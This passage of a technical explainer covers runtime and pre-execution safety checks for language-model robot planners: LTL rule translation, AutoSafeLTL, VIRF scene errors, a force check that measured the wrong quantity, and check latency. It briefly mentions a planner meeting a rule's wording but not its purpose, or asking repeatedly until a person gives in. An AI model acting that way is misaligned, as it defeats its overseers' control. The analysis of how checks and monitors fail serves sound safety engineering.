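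The user changes the rules here, so the planner can't relax them. The system also translates each hard constraint's formula back into English so the user can accept or delete it before it takes effect, which would be a sensible step in any rule change. But the system still shows the user plans that break hard constraints, marked as invalid and ranked by the number of violations. That works for a holiday plan, which someone will read before booking a flight, but a robot's check would have to withhold invalid plans.

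Making a soft constraint hard counts as adding a constraint, and making a hard constraint soft counts as removing one. A user might be free to make either change to a rule like "don't vacuum after 10 pm". For "stay a metre away from people", the user could reasonably demand more distance, but shouldn't be able to turn the minimum into a preference halfway through a task.

The three designs therefore change different things:

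| Design | Changes to the rules themselves | Changes to which rules apply | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicGuard | Adds and removes learned rules | None separate from the rules | The critic, and a count of attempted violations |
| Constraint Space | Adds rules between tasks | Adds and removes rules during a task | The inspector, with a reviewing model for permanent changes |
| U-Define | Adds, edits and removes rules, and changes how strict they are | None separate from the rules | The user |

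Changing which rules apply to a task is less permanent than changing the rules themselves, because an omitted rule is still available for later tasks. But that doesn't help during the current task, since the omitted rule can't block a plan.

### Rules that conflict or do not fit

A fixed rule can also prevent a robot from completing its tasks. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a check on six tasks for simulated robot arms. One rule kept the arm out of a zone that, as configured, ran across the middle of the workspace. The check discarded the arm's entire action on 75 to 100% of steps, and the robot completed none of the six tasks. On five of them, the check removed 98 to 100% of violations, so it looked almost perfect when scored on violations alone.

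Replanning couldn't have helped much when the rule blocked the space where the robot had to work. Because rules stay fixed during a task, there has to be a way to correct a wrong one between tasks. A planner may also satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose.

The same study tested a release process for robot skills, and this process could be adapted to rules. A gate evaluated each new version of a skill and rejected it if it performed worse than the current one. The gate rejected all 12 versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse, though the way they calibrated it made this likely. It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. A similar gate for rules could run a proposed constraint set on recorded tasks and compare its violations and completed tasks with those of the current set. The old version should stay available in case the new one causes trouble. In the skills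 study, a monitor that looked for drops in performance after release missed three of the 12 bad versions.

To find conflicts in advance, a designer has to test the rules together with the tasks the robot is likely to receive. C1, C2 and C3 don't contradict one another, because a robot that stays in the kitchen obeys all three, but they become a problem when the goal is the bathroom. If two rules can conflict, the designer can also decide beforehand which takes priority, and that order stays fixed as part of the constraint set.

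Some conflicts will still come up during a task, and then someone has to abandon the task or grant an exception. Deleting the rule would permit far more than the task needs. The lunar mission has a narrower solution, which is to write the possibility of approval into the rule:

$$G(\text{remove live module} \rightarrow \text{approved by Earth}).$$

Approval changes a fact and leaves the constraint set the same, so every other rule still applies. The rover can ask for approval, but nothing it does can make "approved by Earth" true. A refusal lasts for the rest of the run, so the planner can't keep asking until someone gives in. In the bathroom example, C3 could allow the robot into the bedroom only if a particular person has approved that visit.

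Deciding who that person should be is harder. SafeGate relies on the user to add rules for new hazards. The user knows the home and the people in it, but also wants the robot to finish the task, and may write a condition that is too weak. In a private home, there may be nobody else to ask. In a hospital, a nurse can request an exception and someone responsible for patient safety can decide whether to grant it.

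Whoever decides whether to override a rejection needs an accurate description of the proposed action. This should come from the check's own record, because the planner might leave out the fact that caused the rejection. Qin and colleagues designed an override interface for their checking layer that shows the proposed action, the risk and the reason for involving a person, and logs the decision. The interface can also let a person control the robot directly, in which case the designer has to decide in advance which constraints still apply to the person's commands.

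An exception should also expire no later than the end of the task. If people approve the same exception every day, they will probably stop reading the requests, so it would be better to revise the rule and release a new version.

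## Why can an approved plan be unsafe, or a safe one be rejected?

A check with fixed constraints and no way around it can still return the wrong verdict, because it tests a prediction. Suppose it approves the plan $\pi$ using the constraint set $K$, the facts $F$ and a model $M$ of what actions do. At best, it has established that

$$\sigma \models K \quad\text{for every}\quad \sigma \in \operatorname{Runs}(M, F, \pi),$$

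where the runs are those the model permits from the facts in $F$. The real run is safe in the way people intended if four conditions hold:

- The constraints say what their authors meant and cover the hazards that matter.
- The facts are true.
- The model predicts what the actions will do.
- The check finishes before the robot acts and before the facts change.

If the facts, the predictions and the timing are right, the real run of an approved plan is one of the runs the check tested, so it obeys $K$. If the rules are also right, a run that obeys $K$ is safe. An error in the facts, predictions, timing or rules can make the check approve an unsafe plan or reject a safe one.

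| Source of the error | Unsafe plan approved | Safe plan rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Nobody wrote a rule about bleach | A rule meant for flammable liquids covers all liquids |
| Facts | The scene description lists a metal pot as plastic | The scene description lists a ceramic pot as metal |
| Predicted effects | The model assumes that every grasp succeeds | The model assumes that every fast movement hits something |
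| Timing | A person steps in after the check | A person who was in the way has already left |

### Rules that don't say what people meant

A mistranslated rule can make the check approve an unsafe plan or reject a safe one. Robots using the safety chip broke more constraints and finished fewer tasks when no expert had verified its formulas.

If a correct formula already exists, a program can test a translation against it. Zhan and colleagues do this when they ask language models to translate household safety rules into LTL. The translation $\varphi$ and the reference formula $\psi$ are equivalent if no run satisfies one and breaks the other, so the program searches for a run that satisfies

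$$(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi) \vee (\psi \wedge \neg\varphi).$$

If a model translated the living-room rule with strong until instead of weak until, the search could return a run in which the robot stays in the kitchen forever. That run satisfies the weak version but violates the strong one.

A new rule has no reference formula, but a program could compare two candidate translations and show the rule's author a run on which they differ. Most people would find it easier to say whether the robot may stay in the kitchen than to choose between $U$ and $W$.

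Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, also search for runs on which two formulas disagree, but they use the result to correct the description of the task. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, starts with an instruction in English, a description of the surroundings and safety rules already written in LTL. It works as follows:

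1. A language model translates the instruction into an LTL formula.
2. A program checks the formula's grammar, and a language model matches its propositions with those in the rules, so that "go straight 500 m" and "straight 500 m" count as the same thing.
3. A program converts the task formula and each rule into automata and looks for a run that the task formula allows but the rule forbids.
4. If there is one, a language model interprets this counterexample and suggests a change. The first model rewrites the task formula, and the new version goes through the same checks.

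In the bathroom example, the task formula might be $F\,\text{bathroom}$, which only requires the robot to get there eventually. This allows the robot to walk there directly from the kitchen, which C1 forbids, so the direct walk is a counterexample. A corrected formula could be

$$F\,\text{bathroom} \;\wedge\; \big((\neg\,\text{bathroom})\;W\;\text{living room}\big).$$

Li and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 50 sets of driving directions. In 98% of cases, the first draft allowed something the rule forbade. The loop produced a final formula in 36 cases, after six rounds on average. The violation rate among these was 0% by design, because the system outputs only formulas that pass the check. The other 14 cases produced no formula within 25 rounds, which Li and colleagues attribute to software failures and to tasks with no compliant version.

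A corrected formula can also comply with the rules but no longer describe the task. Li and colleagues judged 88% of the results consistent with the original instructions. In their example, the car first has to drive straight for 200 m. If $p$ stands for that drive, the corrected formula contains the requirement $F p \vee G \neg p$, meaning that the car either eventually does this or never does. Every journey satisfies this requirement, so the correction has removed the instruction to drive straight.

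AutoSafeLTL also assumes that the safety rules are correct. If someone had mistranslated C1, the loop would make the task comply with the mistranslation. This could easily happen. The rule in the driving tests, read literally, requires a car that never turns right and never drives 500 m straight to be at its destination from the start. The high failure rate of the first drafts may be due as much to this rule as to the drafts themselves.

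### Human review and missing rules

Wu and colleagues used a language model to draft 124 rules from safety documents. Three experts accepted 63 without changes, edited 29 and rejected 32, leaving 92 rules. Most of the edits fixed syntax or names, but eight changed what a rule covered. One kind of error was applying a rule to all liquids when the hazard involved only flammable ones. The experts also removed hazards that the model had inferred without support from the source text.

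The experts spent about 3.5 minutes on each rule, or roughly seven hours for all 124. That is little time for a check that may run for years, and the review was necessary because about half the drafts had to be corrected or discarded. But the audit includes only the errors that the experts caught.

Wu and colleagues print a simplified form of one accepted rule, which classifies a knife as dangerous if it has touched both raw meat and vegetables. But the underlying principle they describe is that after cutting raw meat, the robot must wash the knife before it cuts vegetables. The printed rule ignores the order and the washing. It would reject a plan that cuts the vegetables first, and it could keep rejecting plans that use a washed knife unless another part of the system erased the record of what the knife had touched.

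Reviewing the draft rules can't reveal a hazard that none of them mentions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that without a suitable rule, their check wouldn't stop a robot from putting a cat in the microwave. They expect a general rule about living things to cover this case. The open-world assumption doesn't help, because it applies to missing facts rather than missing rules. If the cat's presence is known and no rule mentions living things, there is no missing fact for the check to request.

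Testing may not reveal a missing rule either. The VIRF team used a household simulator with no children, pets or raw meat, so a missing rule about any of these would not affect the score. The team also tested a few such hazards on computer-generated pictures, including a child holding a knife, but it had already written rules for those hazards. When VIRF ran with only part of its rule set, up to 11.0% of final plans were hazardous, which gives some idea of how much missing rules can reduce safety.

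### Objects the check doesn't know about

VIRF checks a plan against a description of the scene. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, builds this description in three stages. It first lists every object it can find, then examines a cropped image of each one to identify its material and state, and finally determines how the objects are arranged. Wu and colleagues compared this with a version that used a specialised object detector for the first stage.

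| Average over 30 simulated scenes | Vision-language model finds the objects | Detector finds the objects |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of object labels | 76.3% | 35.8% |
| Objects listed | 174.4 | 108.8 |
| Time per scene | 168.4 s | 85.2 s |

The accuracy figure is an F1 score, which combines missed objects and false detections. If $TP$ is the number of correct labels, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed ones, then

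$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Suppose a kitchen contains 100 objects. A system that finds 62 of them and reports none that aren't there scores $124/162 \approx 77\%$. A system that finds all 100 but also reports 62 that aren't there scores $200/262 \approx 76\%$. A score of 76.3% could therefore mean that the system missed more than a third of the objects or none of them, a difference that matters greatly for safety. The score also covers only the objects' names, although many of VIRF's rules depend on materials, states and positions.

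Wu and colleagues prefer the slower version because they consider missing a real object worse than reporting one that isn't there. If the scene description includes a bottle with unknown contents, the check can request that information. If the description omits the bottle, the check can't apply a rule about bleach near ammonia to it, so it finds no violation and approves the plan. The verdict doesn't indicate that an object is missing.

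In the test that added errors to the scene description, every error left a clue: a fact was contradictory, a fact was marked as unknown, or the plan needed a knife that the description didn't list. The test therefore doesn't cover errors that leave no such clue, such as a missed bleach bottle that the plan never mentions or a metal pot listed as plastic.

Including a nonexistent object in the scene description is less dangerous, but it can make a task impossible. Wu and colleagues suggest that the replanning loop can correct such errors. This requires checking the scene again, because revising the plan alone won't remove a nonexistent bottle from the description.

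### Predictions and measurements

VIRF gives each action one certain outcome. If the plan puts a bowl in the microwave, the simulation puts it there every time. On a real robot, the bowl might slip. If each action went as predicted 98% of the time, independently of the others, a seven-step plan would go exactly as simulated in only

$$0.98^7 \approx 87\%$$

of runs. Many of the other runs would be harmless, but the check would have approved none of them, which is why the robot also needs a monitor during execution. Some effects are also beyond a simple simulation. As Zhan and colleagues note, limits on force or exposure to heat require detailed physics.

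The software must also measure the quantity the rule is about. In *Learning Without Losing Identity*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) reported zero safety violations for simulated robots governed by the runtime check whose keep-out zone covered the middle of the workspace. They withdrew the safety claim in a revised version, *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, after comparing the code with its description.

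One of its rules was supposed to limit contact force to 20 newtons. The code never read a contact force. It took the size of the commanded movement, $\lVert a \rVert$, multiplied it by 15 and compared the result with 20:

$$15\,\lVert a \rVert \leq 20, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lVert a \rVert \leq 1.33.$$

An earlier step had already capped the movement at 1.5, so the supposed force limit was a second, slightly stricter speed limit. An arm pressing hard on someone's hand with a commanded movement of 0.5 would score 7.5 and pass, while an arm moving through empty air at 1.4 would score 21 and trigger the limit. If the planner were then told that the force was 21 newtons and the limit 20, it might loosen the robot's grip, which would not change the score.

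The check also used the wrong position for the arm. The simulator never supplied the arm's position under the name used in the code, so the code defaulted to the origin of the coordinate system. The arm never went there, but the origin lay inside the keep-out zone, so the check blocked every action. If the zone had been somewhere else, the same mistake could have let the arm enter it undetected.

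Qin and colleagues later supplied the real position and ran the check again. On a task with two arms, it still prevented only 34.9% of violations, reducing them from 6,099 to 3,973, because it tracked only one arm.

They recommend two simple tests that would have exposed the main faults. One confirms that the position the check receives matches the position the simulator reports. The other runs a movement known to be safe and confirms that the check allows it. The force rule needs a similar test, in which the arm presses on a force sensor and someone compares the sensor's reading with the check's.

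### Verdicts that come too late

VIRF takes one to two seconds to check a single step, and about three seconds to find a safe plan when it checks in parallel. Nearly all of that time goes to logical inference. A controller that sends 50 commands a second, like the one in Rodríguez and Sánchez's four-legged robot, has 20 milliseconds for each command and would send about 150 in the time VIRF takes to find a safe plan.

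Suppose a robot must stay 1.25 m from people, and someone 2 m away walks towards it at 1.4 m/s. She reaches the limit after

$$\frac{2.00 - 1.25}{1.4} \approx 0.54 \text{ seconds}.$$

A check that takes three seconds would respond long after she had crossed the limit. One that runs every 20 milliseconds gets 26 readings before she reaches it, but the robot needs some of that time to stop or move away.

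Simple physical checks are easily fast enough. The one Qin and colleagues tested took at most 0.029 milliseconds per action, because it only compared a few numbers with fixed limits. But a check like that can't detect the danger of putting a bottle of bleach next to a bottle of ammonia, so robots also need checks that can. It makes sense to divide the work between the two kinds by how quickly the relevant facts can change.

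| Fact | How quickly it can change | When to check it |
|---|---|---|
| What a pot is made of | Not during the task | Before approving the plan |
| Whether a burner is on | Within seconds | Just before each action that depends on it |
| How far away a person is | Within a fraction of a second | At every control step |

The age of the facts used in a safety check matters as much as the speed of the check. VIRF's camera system takes nearly three minutes to describe a scene. By then, a person could have moved anywhere in the building, although the pot will still be metal.

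The slow check can also pass its assumptions to the fast one. If the slow check approves a plan to carry a kettle on the assumption that the doorway stays clear, the fast check can monitor the doorway and stop the robot if someone appears. The planner then gets a report that the assumption has failed, and can wait or choose another route.

The slow check needs a deadline too. Wu and colleagues chose a logic in which every query is guaranteed to end, because a check that might run forever could leave the robot without a verdict. But the guarantee doesn't limit how long a query can take. If time runs out, the check should return "unknown" and withhold approval, even though it hasn't found anything wrong with the plan.

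### How one false fact produces two wrong verdicts

Suppose a robot has to heat soup in a white enamelled steel bowl, which its camera system records as ceramic because the two look alike. The robot's rules forbid running the microwave with metal inside and putting ceramic on a lit burner, where it could crack.

The planner first proposes heating the bowl in the microwave. The check finds no metal in the plan and approves it. Before the robot starts, someone else begins using the microwave, so the planner proposes using the stove instead. The new plan would be safe, but the check rejects it and returns a report: "Step 2 puts the bowl on a lit burner. The bowl is ceramic, and ceramic can crack on a burner. Suggested repair: use the microwave."

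| Plan | Verdict if the bowl is ceramic | Correct verdict for the steel bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the bowl in the microwave | Admissible | Inadmissible |
| Heat the bowl on the stove | Inadmissible | Admissible |

The planner follows the advice and waits for the microwave. The check approves the plan again, the robot switches the microwave on, and the metal bowl sparks.

Nothing in the report would give a planner reason to doubt it. The rule is real, the reasoning is valid, and the suggested repair has passed the same check. The explanation is also faithful, because it gives the rule and the fact that produced the verdict. Yet here it steers the planner away from a safe plan and towards a dangerous one. After a rejection without an explanation, the planner might also have gone back to the microwave, but it would have had less reason to prefer that to pouring the soup into a saucepan.

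More replanning wouldn't help, because each round changes the plan but leaves the false fact in place. After the rejection, the planner may also wrongly keep this bowl off the stove for the rest of the task.

The error is easiest to catch in the rejection report, which states that the bowl is ceramic. If the report also gives the camera as the source, a person reading it could correct the mistake, or the robot could test the bowl with a magnet. But the approval was the dangerous verdict, and approvals normally come without reasons. A safer design would list the assumptions behind each approval, such as "the bowl is not metal", and have the robot confirm any that could cause serious harm if wrong.

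VIRF would not ask about this bowl, because the data on its material is neither missing nor contradictory. If the camera system reported only 70% confidence in the material, the check could treat it as unknown and ask. The designer would have to choose the confidence threshold. A high threshold would catch more enamelled bowls, but the robot would also ask about many bowls that really are ceramic.
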